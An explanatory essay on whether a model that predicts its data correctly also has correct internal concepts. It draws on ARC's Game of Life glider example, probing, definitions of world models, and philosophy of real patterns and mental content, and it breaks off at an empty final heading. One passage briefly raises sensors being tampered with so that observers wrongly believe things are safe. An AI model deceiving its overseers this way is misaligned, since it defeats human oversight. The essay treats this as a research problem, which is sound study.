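# When a Model's Predictions Are Right, Are Its Concepts Right?

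## What can be wrong when the predictions are right

A machine-learning model learns by predicting data, such as the next word of a text, the next frame of a video or the next position of a planet. Its training data usually don't list the kinds of thing they describe. Researchers still find internal states in such models that correlate with those kinds, such as a value that rises when a product review is favourable, or a set of values that tracks where the pieces are on a game board. A concept representation is an internal state or variable of this sort, which stands for a kind, a property or a quantity at a coarser level than the data. Low-level predictions are the model's forecasts of the data themselves. These can be very good, but it is an open question how much their success reveals about the model's concepts, or what it would mean for a concept to be right.

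### Two sensors and a hidden grid

A small example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, contains most of the difficulty. It is set in the Game of Life, a toy universe devised by the mathematician John Conway. *The Game of Life, Part I* (Gardner, 1970) introduced it to the public. Space is an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead, and time moves in ticks. At each tick, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live. All cells change at once, and there are no other laws. These rules produce patterns that stay still, patterns that blink, and the glider, a shape made of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four ticks.

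In ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), Paul Christiano imagines scientists who observe this universe and see almost none of it. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each sensor reports at every tick whether its own cell is live. The scientists do not know the rules. They notice that each sensor fires on 0.1% of ticks. If the two had nothing to do with each other, B would fire exactly 100 ticks after A on 0.0001% of ticks. It does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. So they suspect that some object travels from A to B, and they name it a "glider", with no idea that it consists of five cells. (Twenty-five diagonal steps at four ticks each make the hundred.)

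The scientists then train a generative model, a program that turns a string of random bits into a pair of sensor records. They train it to give high probability to the records they have collected, and the trained model reproduces the surprising frequency of A-B patterns. ARC stipulates that the model uses the random bits to fill a large grid in which one cell in ten is live, runs the rules of Life for 1,000 ticks, and outputs what happened at the two sensor cells.

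The sensor readings are observables, variables that appear in the data. The other cells of the grid are latent variables, which don't appear in the data but which the model includes to explain it. A model's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Here they include the state of every cell at every tick, while in a language model they are long unlabelled lists of numbers.

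Researchers have two main tools for studying activations. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether there is a glider on the diagonal. An intervention changes an internal state to see how the output changes. The scientists could delete five live cells halfway between the sensors, let the grid run on, and see whether B still fires on time. Both are worth doing because a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that one part of a network's activations could contain a readable representation of the world while the later computation uses only another part.

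The model has variables only for cells, so no single variable is "the glider". The scientists cannot simply train a probe, because a probe needs labelled examples of gliders and they have only A-B patterns. ARC proposes using the reason that A-B patterns are common. The starting grid happens to contain the five cells of a glider about 0.004% of the time, per cell. If nothing gets in its way, the glider crosses A and then, 100 ticks later, B. This rough account gives a rate of A-B patterns forty times what it would be if A and B were independent. To judge a new A-B pattern, the scientists check whether a glider appeared in the model's grid and had a clear path. If so, the pattern was due to a glider.

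### Accuracy, aptness and match

Suppose the scientists now have a glider detector of some kind. There are several quite different complaints one could make about it.

One possible fault is that a concept's representation fires at the wrong times. An accurate representation is present when the concept applies and absent when it does not. The crudest glider detector would fire on every A-B pattern. ARC illustrates this with made-up rates for what it would catch: gliders 0.004% of the time, coincidences 0.0001%, and "acorns" (small patterns that spread outward and might set off both sensors) 0.000001%. At those rates, about one firing in forty would be false. The detector could also fire falsely when one glider crosses A and a different one crosses B, or when a glider crashes after A and the wreck throws off a new one towards B. In all these cases the sensors can read just as they would if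 a single glider had crossed both, so a model could predict the readings perfectly while the detector was wrong.

Another complaint is that "glider" was a poor concept to detect. A concept is apt if it groups cases in a way that serves explanation, compression or generalisation, by a stated standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* sets out the philosopher Daniel Dennett's case for gliders. An observer can predict Life cell by cell, at the physical level, which takes a great deal of work but has no exceptions. She can also predict at the design level, in terms of gliders and "eaters" (patterns that destroy a glider and survive). This is far quicker but needs "usually" clauses, because stray debris can break a glider. If the standard is quick prediction, the concept is apt where space is fairly empty. On a crowded grid, a detector could find everything people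 call a glider, without error, but this would help very little with prediction because most gliders would hit something within a few ticks.

The remaining complaint is that a model's concept may not match the word used for it, meaning that it picks out different cases from the concept people express by that word. In Life, patterns called glider guns emit one glider after another, and anybody who plays the game would call each of these a glider. ARC's method, in its basic form, would probably flag them as anomalies, because its account of A-B patterns includes the fact that gliders form by chance in the starting grid, and a glider from a gun did not form that way. The method has picked out something like "glider that was there from the beginning". That concept may be accurate by its own definition, and it compresses the training data as well as the ordinary concept does if guns never occur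 there, but it isn't what people mean by "glider". ARC suggests looking for the *latest* common cause of the two firings, which ought to be the glider in flight rather than its whole history, but says it does not know whether this will work.

Another difficulty with match is that people may not have settled what they mean by a concept. In *Ontology in the Game of Life*, Steinhart (2012) works through a series of definitions of a glider. A glider can't be just a region of the right shape, because its cells must be live. It can't be five live cells at one instant, because a glider lasts. A numbered sequence of such arrangements gets its order from the numbering and not from the glider. A chain of linked arrangements may join pieces scattered anywhere in space and time, and a chain of successive moments may lack any causal connection. Even a causally connected chain need not keep returning to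 the same shapes, which is what everyone notices about gliders. Playing the game never requires choosing among these definitions, but grading a detector on unusual cases does.

ARC has the same problem when it moves from gliders to strawberries. Its method would not count an atom-for-atom replica as a strawberry, because a copying machine, rather than the usual history of strawberries, explains why the replica's properties occur together. Christiano writes that he first thought this was a bug but is now fairly convinced that it is the right behaviour. Plenty of people would disagree with him, and no measurement of the model would settle the question. The distinction that matters in practice is between observations caused by people who really are safe and observations caused by someone tampering with the sensors, and ARC wants a method that can tell them apart.

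### Is anything left to be wrong about?

On one view, a model that gets every low-level fact right can't be wrong about anything else. The state of every cell at every tick already determines where the gliders are, so the word "glider" is just a convenient shorthand for a list of cells. Runestone Academy's *Realism*, a section of an online textbook, gives a blunt version of this view, that only cells exist and gliders are like constellations. It then gives the obvious reply that hurricanes and people are also persistent patterns in smaller things.

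On the other view, a model that predicts perfectly may still contain an internal state that sorts cases wrongly, or one that would mislead if it were used for a new task. Philosophers call the first problem misrepresentation, meaning that an internal state represents something as true when it is false.

The first view seems right about the grid, since anyone given all the cells and a definition of a glider can work out where the gliders are. But this only shows what can be computed from the predictions. It leaves open whether any state inside the model works out where the gliders are, or does so correctly. Li and colleagues describe an extreme case, a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the list of moves in a table. The program would never err, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

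There is limited evidence of a gap in real systems. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) gave language models labelled examples of a hidden rule and tested them in two ways on the same new cases. When the models simply labelled the cases, they were right 67% to 83% of the time. When the models put the rule into words and the researchers applied it, the stated rule was right only 50% to 63% of the time, and it reversed about a third of the labels that the models had got right. When the hidden rule required at least a certain number of attributes, the stated threshold tended to be too high. But the rule a model writes out is not the internal state that produced its labels, and the labels themselves were imperfect. The result shows that a model can give correct answers without stating the correct concept, but not that its internal concept was wrong.

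### Correct for what?

Much of this dispute goes away once we specify what "the predictions are correct" covers. Correctness needs a standard from outside the model. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) makes this part of its definition, giving the example of an output that is correct if it agrees with a pathologist's annotation of a laboratory test. The standard always applies to certain observables, over certain inputs, up to a certain time horizon.

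First, the observables may be too limited to distinguish a right model from a wrong one. The scientists could have ended up with a much simpler model than ARC's. It would scatter firings at random and, one time in ten after A fires, make B fire 100 ticks later. This model would reproduce every frequency mentioned so far, with a latent variable, roughly "B is due", but no grid, cells or gliders. Only a third sensor, placed between A and B, would expose the difference. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) proves a general version of this point for a formal task in which a learner must complete a structure from a set of constraints while part of the world is withheld. A completion can satisfy every constraint supplied and still disagree with the withheld part. In one worked example, two different completions satisfy the constraints, but only one fits the world.

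Narrow coverage is not always a defect. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that the law predicts well even when somebody intervenes on one of the three, and that it leaves the underlying mechanism unspecified. Temperature is a very good concept for predicting these quantities, but the law doesn't help with questions about single molecules. Similarly, a network that forecasts planetary orbits may get only the positions right and contain nothing that corresponds to a force.

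Inputs matter because a score is an average over the cases tested. If the training episodes contain no glider guns, "glider" and "glider that was there from the beginning" get the same score. Those episodes also provide little evidence about a machine built inside the Game of Life to convince the scientists that a glider has passed, which ARC points out is possible. Li and colleagues remark that arguments over what a network has learned often come down to whether its good performance could carry over beyond the test data.

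Which concepts are apt for a model depends partly on how far ahead people score its predictions. To predict Life one tick ahead, a network only needs to count neighbours, and the concept of a glider adds nothing, but over 100 ticks that concept saves a great deal of work. Researchers have studied both single-tick and longer predictions in Life. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) is about learning to predict several ticks at once with the steps between hidden, whereas *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) keeps to a single tick.

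A network can also score almost perfectly on one tick and still make many errors over a longer run. On a grid of 10,000 cells, a network that gets 99.99% of cells right makes about one error per tick. If it runs on its own output for 100 ticks, it will make about a hundred new errors. Each can spread, and a single wrong cell in the wrong place can destroy a glider. Watching a pattern for a limited time may also not show what it eventually does. Conway followed the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern, for 460 ticks and could not tell whether it would go on forever. Gardner reports in an addendum that it settles down after 1,103 ticks, with six gliders travelling outward.

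People who think perfect prediction leaves nothing out tend to mean predicting every cell, on every possible grid, for all time, while those who worry about wrong concepts usually mean predicting something like two sensors over a finite set of training episodes. They could agree on most cases if they said which kind of prediction they meant. They would still disagree about a model that forecasts every cell but also contains a bad glider detector, though that disagreement is much smaller than the one they seem to be having.

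### What people mean by a "world model"

The phrase "world model" causes similar confusion. Li and colleagues begin with psychology, where Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. In control theory, Conant and Ashby interpret their well-known theorem as showing that any minimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Some cognitive scientists mean a probabilistic causal model, which is a demanding standard. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model covers both the state of the environment and how actions change it. In work on networks that predict sequences, the phrase often means only that researchers can use a simple rule to read the state of the world, such as the position in a game of Othello, from the network's activations.

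Their own definition is close to this last and modest sense. Let $W$ be the world and $\alpha$ the process of observation that turns it into data. Let $f_1$ be the first part of the network, which turns the data into activations. A world model is then a simplified picture $M$ of the world, together with a function $\varphi$ that gives the true picture for each state of the world and a probe $g$ that reads the picture from the activations, such that

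$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

In words, observing the world, running the network and applying the probe must give the same answer as simplifying the world directly. Both $\varphi$ and $g$ have to be simple, or else the probe could compute the simplified world by itself. Li and colleagues call the world model *learned* if no equally simple function could compute the simplified world directly from the input, and *emergent* if none could compute it from the output. It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the network's output, and *local* if all this holds only for some states of the world. They suspect that local world models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. The definition doesn't require the network to predict well or to simulate the effects of actions.

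The equation also shows how much the observables matter. Suppose the scientists replace their generative model with a network that forecasts the next sensor readings from the two sensor records so far, and they want $M$ to be "a glider is now on its way from A to B". Consider two grids that have produced identical records up to this moment. On one, a glider has just crossed A. On the other, a bit of debris blinked there. The network receives the same input in both cases, so its activations are identical and the probe gives the same answer, which is false for one of the grids. However good the network's forecasts are, its internal states can carry at most a probability that a glider is there. ARC's generative model avoids this problem only because it makes up a whole grid from random bits, and its gliders are in that made-up grid rather than the one containing the sensors.

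## Philosophical argument: what makes a higher-level statement true

The cells of a Life grid determine where its gliders are. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second differs too. Two grids with the same live cells at every tick must therefore have the same gliders. Many philosophers think that chemical facts supervene on physical facts, and that whether a person is in pain supervenes on the state of their brain.

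A model can have all the lower-level facts right and still get the higher-level facts wrong. Supervenience guarantees that some function leads from the lower-level state to the higher-level fact, but it doesn't specify which function. Two zoologists could agree about every neuron in a shrimp, agree that pain supervenes on neurons, and still disagree about whether the shrimp is in pain.

Supervenience is also too easy to satisfy to pick out good concepts. Three cells of a Life grid have eight possible states, and there are 4,140 ways to sort eight states into groups. Every grouping supervenes on the cells. One of them sorts the states by the number of live cells, which is the sort of quantity the rules of Life use, while most of the others are useless. Anyone could compute all 4,140 from a model that predicts the three cells perfectly. If some groupings are better than others, the standard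 must come from something other than supervenience or accuracy in predicting the cells.

### Levels as features of our models

In *Reductionism* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues that levels belong to our models of things and not to the things themselves. For example, a computer model of a Boeing 747's aerodynamics may not represent any quarks, although the aircraft is made of them. Engineers leave them out because they could never finish the calculation. A complete quark-level model would predict the flight better, and nothing in it would have to stand for a wing, though a person who studied the model could work out the facts about the wings. Yudkowsky accepts that aircraft have wings but denies that the laws of physics contain wings as causes in addition to the particles and forces.

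On this view, a perfect low-level predictor can't be wrong about wings if nothing in it represents them. If something in it does, even a strict reductionist can accept that the representation might be faulty, just as a model that predicts every cell in the Game of Life correctly could have a bad glider detector.

Yudkowsky's *The Useful Idea of Truth* goes further and allows that a flawless predictor could be wrong about the lower level too. Suppose someone fires a photon into the void between galaxies, and the universe expands until the photon is so far away that it can never affect an observation on Earth. One physicist thinks the photon continues to exist, and another thinks it vanishes at that point. They will always predict the same observations, but Yudkowsky thinks the second physicist is wrong.

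In the same essay, a professor of literature teaches that certain authors are "post-utopians", a term Yudkowsky made up. A student can learn which authors to list and get full marks, even if the word describes nothing about their books. Yudkowsky allows that the word might still mean something. If many professors separately read new work by unknown authors and gave the same answers, they would have to be detecting some feature of the writing. Similarly, a model could forecast exam marks perfectly with a "post-utopian" state that tracks only the professor's habits.

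### Kinds that physics does not have

Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor thought that higher-level sciences do more than save time. Putnam's *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) describes a rigid board with a round hole an inch across and a square hole an inch wide, and a square peg slightly narrower than an inch. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. Someone with unlimited computing power could deduce this from the positions and forces of all the atoms, but Putnam considers that a very bad explanation, if it is an explanation at all. His own explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg is too wide from corner to corner for the round hole. This explanation would work just as well for any other rigid material.

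Fodor makes the point about laws in *Special Sciences* (1974). Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges. These can involve coins, banknotes or a signature on a cheque. They have no interesting physical property in common, so no term of physics picks them out. A physicist could list every physical form that money has taken and still not know which new forms would count as money.

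For Putnam and Fodor, a perfect low-level predictor without the concept of money would be right about every event, but it would lack something worth having, because nothing in it would capture a true generalisation such as Gresham's law. If the model did have a state for money, but that state picked out only metal coins, the concept would be wrong, because Gresham's law isn't about metal.

Christian List (2019), in *Levels*, gives these ideas a formal shape. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all the ways the world could be at the lower level, and $\Omega'$ the set of all the ways it could be at the higher level. A higher-level world is "thinner" than a lower-level one, since it omits the lower-level detail, but it settles every fact at its own level. A supervenience mapping $\sigma : \Omega \to \Omega'$ takes each lower-level world to the higher-level world that it determines. Usually many lower-level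 worlds lead to the same higher-level one, just as many arrangements of the molecules in a flask of water amount to the same overall state of the water. If $E'$ is the set of higher-level worlds in which a statement is true, then the statement is true in the lower-level world $\omega$ exactly when

$$\sigma(\omega) \in E'.$$

List also connects levels to languages. Any language that has negation and distinguishes consistent from inconsistent sets of sentences has its own set of worlds. Each world settles every sentence in the language and nothing else. Anyone who takes the language at face value has to accept that one of these worlds is the actual one. So "there is a glider here" can be just as true as "this cell is live". A perfect low-level predictor has $\omega$ right, but if it contains a glider state that follows some function other than $\sigma$, it is factually wrong about gliders,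 rather than just describing them awkwardly.

This account gives no reason to prefer one $\sigma$ to another. List writes that he isn't defending any view about what makes a fact physical, chemical or biological. In the simplest version of his framework, a system of levels can include every logically possible way of grouping the underlying worlds, so all 4,140 groupings of the three cells would qualify.

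### A compression test for patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) wanted a standard that some higher-level objects would meet and others would fail. He defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as the Earth's centre of gravity, and many statements about it are true, but nobody has any use for it, whereas physicists use centres of gravity constantly. He proposes that a pattern is real if it allows an exact description of some data that is shorter than an item-by-item list, even if nobody has found that description.

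His example is a set of six printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed them all. It alternated ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, which makes five black bars, and added random noise at a rate of 1% in one frame, 10% in another, 25% in two more, and 33% and 50% in the last two. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it.

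The saving depends on the noise. Suppose each dot independently has the wrong colour with probability $p$. The crudest list gives the number of each wrong dot, and it takes 10 bits to write a number up to 900. At 1% noise there are about nine wrong dots, which cost 90 bits, but at 10% the list is already as long as the frame. A better code takes advantage of the fact that the order of the list doesn't matter. On average, the best possible code for the exceptions needs

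$$900\,\bigl[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]\ \text{bits}.$$

| Noise | Wrong dots (average) | Bits to number each one | Bits with the best code | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 0 |

Stating the rule for the bars takes a fixed number of bits, say 30. By this test, the bars are real in the frames with up to 33% noise but not in the frame with 50%, even though the same program printed all the frames. Dennett accepts this result because he thinks an "indiscernible pattern" is close to a self-contradiction.

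Whether the pattern is there doesn't depend on how the dots were produced. Dennett also makes frames by a different process. He scatters black dots thickly around five centres, then repeatedly picks three dots in a column and gives all three the majority colour, until the edges sharpen. The resulting bars are hard to tell from the printed ones. A detector for bars would be correct to fire on both kinds of frame, but a detector for "printed by the bar program" would be wrong to fire on the second kind.

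Whether a pattern is there can also depend on how much data there is. At 40% noise, the bars save about 26 bits on a single frame, which is less than the 30 bits needed to state the rule. Across a hundred frames with the same bars, they save about 2,600 bits, and the rule still takes 30 bits to state. The same concept could therefore be apt for a learner with a lot of data but not for one with little.

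Dennett's clearest illustration of his view of the perfect low-level predictor is a chess computer in the Game of Life. A pattern of about ten trillion cells could work as a general-purpose computer and play chess against itself. An observer could predict what happens next by calculating every cell over hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out White's best move. As with gliders, calculating the cells takes far longer but has no exceptions, and she could do it without noticing the game. On this account, a perfect predictor can miss a real pattern and can also contain a state for a "pattern" that compresses nothing.

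### Two real patterns in the same data

Many real patterns can exist in the same data. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses the simple bars and, at 33% noise, allows for one miss in three. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His rule is much more complicated, but he misses only 5% of the time. Brown claims that his pattern is the real one and that Jones's is only an appearance. Jones replies that his own rule takes far less work, that it lets him place more bets, and that he would have gone broke if his pattern were an illusion.

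Dennett thinks both patterns are real. For a 900-dot frame, describing the exceptions to Brown's rule takes about 258 bits, compared with about 823 for Jones's. Brown's total description is therefore shorter unless his rule is more than about 566 bits longer than Jones's. But this compares only length, and someone who has to decide quickly, or for whom a miss matters little, may still do better with Jones's rule.

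Jones and Brown make different forecasts, but in a footnote Dennett describes two people who make identical, perfect predictions of a machine's low-level behavior and still interpret it as two different computers. Both think the machine sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett thinks there is no answer to which computer it really is, so their concepts differ and neither person is wrong. If he is right, some questions about whether a model's concept is correct have no answer until somebody says what the concept is for.

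Later philosophers have tried to make the test more selective. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross argue that a pattern is real only if it supports predictions beyond the data in which it was found. It must also track some feature of the world that would otherwise go untracked, which rules out concepts that merely repeat what better ones capture. David Wallace's *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012) puts more weight on explanation. For Wallace, tigers are real because theories that include them explain and predict well, even though tigers don't appear in the equations of physics. Under either test, a model that predicts low-level events perfectly would still be wrong to use a higher-level concept that failed it.

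Millhouse (2021) asks instead how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way. Li and colleagues require probes to be simple for much the same reason, since with a complicated enough interpretation one could find a game of chess in a bucket of water. Manolo Martínez and a co-author derive their criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one string from another. These proposals all measure the length of something, which depends on the language it is written in.

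### Vocabularies that fit better

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) contains the standard example of this problem. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Someone who concludes that all emeralds are grue will expect the emeralds first examined in 2030 to be blue.

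Whether "grue" seems artificial, with a date in its definition, depends on which words we start with. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen". So the brevity of "green" is a reason to prefer it only if we already have some other reason to prefer our vocabulary. Goodman proposed preferring words that people have often used in successful predictions, though this doesn't explain why those words succeeded.

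A perfect low-level predictor avoids part of the difficulty, because it will forecast green emeralds in 2030 whatever vocabulary it uses. A forecast of blue ones would be an ordinary false prediction, which we could check in 2030. The difficulty remains for a model that gets every forecast right but describes emeralds as grue until the date and bleen from then on. Since all its predictions about emeralds are true, it is not obvious that anything is wrong with it.

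Theodore Sider thinks concepts can be wrong even when every belief that uses them is true. His *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) begins with a universe of fluid, red on one side of a flat boundary and blue on the other. He imagines people who ignore this boundary, draw another at an angle to it, and have a different word for the fluid on each side of theirs. They can describe the universe without saying anything false, but Sider holds that they have still made a mistake, because their words don't match the structure of the world. His view gives the strongest verdict against the perfect predictor, since its concepts could be wrong even if all its beliefs were true, whatever anyone wanted to use those concepts for.

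A critic might answer that the vocabulary of the people in the example is only inconvenient, because it takes longer to say where the colour changes. Sider would say that the red-blue vocabulary gives a shorter description because it fits the world's structure. Probably no experiment on a model could decide between these views. But Sider is mainly concerned with the vocabulary of fundamental theory, which would not include words like "glider" and "disease". For those words, it seems enough to ask whether a concept is apt by a stated standard.

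### Approximate truth

Most useful concepts don't fit their cases exactly. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Richard Ngo (2024) considers the statement "the Earth is a sphere" mostly true. But combined with the precisely true statement that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre, it implies that the Earth has no mountains. Ngo concludes that we should judge whole models rather than single sentences. Within the spherical model, all surface points are equally far from the centre. The model as a whole is closer to the truth than a flat one, and it is useful for astronomy but very poor for deciding where to ski.

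A comment under Ngo's post objects to degrees of truth on the grounds that people use the same words in different senses depending on context, and a statement can be simply true or false in each sense. This works well for the Earth, since it is simply true that the distance from the centre to any point on the surface is within about 0.3% of 6,371 kilometres. We can treat a concept in a model the same way, by stating a tolerance and checking whether the concept stays within it.

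A tolerance helps less in comparing two models that are each wrong in several ways. Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and no extra false ones, or fewer false consequences and no fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. Suppose theory A is false and has a true consequence $t$ that theory B lacks. Since A is false, it has a false consequence $f$. Then "$f$ and $t$" is a false consequence of A, and B lacks it because B lacks $t$. So if A has a true consequence that B lacks, it also has a false one that B lacks. A similar argument shows that if A lacks one of B's false consequences, it also lacks one of B's true ones.

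Miller also found a problem with the natural repair, which is to count how many basic features each theory gets right. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann says it is cold, rainy and windy, making one mistake. Bob says it is cold, dry and still, making three. Now call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. In these terms, the true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Bob's description becomes cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which has one mistake, while Ann's becomes cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, which has three.

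The two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. If Ann was nearer the truth, as almost everyone thinks, it must be because rain and wind are better concepts than "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan". So approximate truth can't explain which concepts are good, because measuring it already requires a choice of concepts. Machine learning has an exact measure of how far a model is from its data, called the loss, which penalizes bad predictions. But the loss scores predictions rather than concepts, and Ngo points out that it depends heavily on the evaluation data.

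### Does the observer make the pattern?

Somebody has to choose a tolerance, a vocabulary and a trade-off between simplicity and error. This leads some people to object that higher-level facts are partly facts about the observer. Their favourite example is entropy. Boltzmann's entropy for a gas is

$$S = k \log W,$$

where $k$ is a constant and $W$ is the number of microscopic arrangements that would give the gas the same large-scale properties. In classical physics, positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, a physicist divides the possibilities into small cells and counts those, and the size of the cells is up to her.

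This choice matters less than it seems to. If she makes the cells smaller, $W$ goes up by the same factor for every state of a given amount of gas. This adds the same constant to every entropy, so the differences between entropies stay the same, and only those differences matter when a fixed amount of gas goes from one state to another.

The choice of large-scale properties matters more. The physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that nobody yet knows how to tell apart. Someone removes a partition in a box that separates half a mole of one kind from half a mole of the other at the same pressure. For a chemist who knows of only one kind of argon, the entropy has not changed. For another chemist, who discovers a substance that dissolves one kind and not the other, two different gases have mixed and the entropy has gone up by about 5.8 joules per kelvin. The two chemists have different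 values for the entropy even though the molecules and their motion are the same.

Temperature, like money in Fodor's example, doesn't correspond to the same microscopic quantity in every case. In an ideal gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the light in a hot oven also has a temperature and contains no molecules. Temperature is still just as real, because two bodies at the same temperature exchange no net heat, whatever they are made of and whoever is observing them.

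A defender of real patterns can give the same kind of answer about entropy. The chemists choose which properties to track, but not the consequences. With her new substance, the second chemist could have obtained up to about 1,700 joules of work from letting the gases mix at room temperature. The first chemist, who lacks the substance, can't obtain that work however she describes the gas. Dennett makes a related point about his frames. If someone rewrites the dots as a string of hexadecimal digits, the bars become almost impossible to see, and creatures with different senses might notice patterns that we never would, but all of these patterns are in the data. Some choices of pattern also fail, such as those astrologers make. Dennett remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on them.

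This answer seems right. The observer chooses the question, but not whether the answer is true. Still, there may be more than one good set of questions. There are endless ways to divide a set of data into pattern and noise, and the compression test can leave many of them even after it rejects those that don't shorten the description. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* argues that people learn internal models of the world by extracting real patterns from what they sense. Artificial networks may do the same, but as Jones and Brown show, two successful learners need not extract the same pattern.

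Suppose somebody trains a network to forecast striped frames like Dennett's. Without looking inside it, we can work out that there are no bars at 50% noise, that Jones's rule and Brown's could both be good at 33%, and that calling either rule correct requires a tolerance for error and a purpose. To tell whether the network uses Jones's rule, Brown's rule or neither, we would have to examine its activations and know what would make one of them represent a bar.

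## Philosophical argument: what makes an internal state represent something

We can't call a network's internal state incorrect until something determines what the state is about. Suppose a thermometer that has just been brought up from a cold cellar reads 15 degrees in a room that is at 20. The reading is wrong if it is about the room but right if it is about the liquid inside the thermometer, and we can't tell which from the height of the column.

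The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever causes it, but then a state could never be wrong. Suppose an image model has an internal state that fires for pictures of horses and for a few pictures of cows on dark nights. The state seems to mean "horse", and the model seems to have mistaken some cows for horses. But those cows also cause the state, so by this proposal it means "horse or cow in the dark", and the model has made no mistake. Anything else that causes the state would become part of its meaning in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a statement with "or" in it.

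Measuring accuracy doesn't settle what a state represents, because the score depends on the meaning we assign to the state. Suppose the state fires for 200 horses and five cows in the dark in a set of test pictures. It makes five errors if we score it as "horse", and none if we score it as "horse or cow in the dark". If we chose meanings by their scores, we would always choose the contrived one. Researchers usually choose the label before they run the test, which is sensible, but the five cows then count as errors only relative to that label.

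A related problem concerns distance. A horse can affect an image model only through pixels, so the state also fires for a certain range of pixel patterns. If the state represents those patterns, it is again never wrong. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober checked eight theories that define meaning by causes and probabilities, along with 240 hybrids of them. Some handle the disjunction problem and some handle the distance problem, but none handles both.

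### Information and learning

Fred Dretske's answer combines information with a history of learning. A state *indicates* a condition if, given the state and normal background circumstances, the probability of the condition is 1. A state therefore can't indicate a horse when there is no horse, so indication alone can't explain mistakes. Dretske adds a learning period, in which a teacher corrects the learner until only horses trigger the state. The state then has the function of indicating horses. If a cow later triggers it, the state fails to perform that function and misrepresents the cow as a horse.

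Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning stops. He also argued that a cow in the dark would have set off the state even on the last day of lessons. So perhaps the learner acquired a "horse or cow in the dark" state and happened to meet only horses. The teacher meant "horse", but Dretske can't appeal to this, because he is trying to explain how thoughts get their meanings, and the teacher's intention is itself a thought.

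The objection about when learning stops matters less for a network, because engineers end training at a known step and usually leave the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) alone after that. But the objection about the last day of lessons is just as strong for a network. If the training pictures included no dark cows, nothing in the training favours "horse" over the contrived alternative. Another difficulty is that, throughout training, a network's state for horses usually responds to some things that aren't horses, so by Dretske's strict definition it never indicated horses.

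Fodor himself proposed that cows seen in the dark set off the state only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too, whereas better lighting could break the link with cows without affecting the link with horses. The state therefore means "horse". Critics reply that an electrode could set off a brain state even if horses did not. Researchers often do something similar in networks by writing new numbers directly into the activations. It is also unclear why the link with cows would depend on the link with horses unless the state already meant "horse".

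According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have no generally accepted way to tell which of a state's causes fix its meaning. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* mentions philosophers who consider the whole project of explaining what gives mental states their meaning a failure, though its author thinks the project made important progress.

One common criticism of the idea that language models have beliefs also relies on causal theories. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. They argue that when one islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus can't know what the message is about, because it has had no contact with anything on the islands. A model that learns only from text would be in the same position.

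In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reply that horses cause people to write about horses, and this writing affects the model, so the causal chain is just longer than usual. They also note that a barometer can represent a coming storm that has no effect on it, because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Many current models take images as well as text. This seems a good answer to the claim that there is no connection at all. But a longer chain worsens the problem of distance, since the model's internal state could now be about horses, reports of horses, or the word "horse".

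### What training selects for

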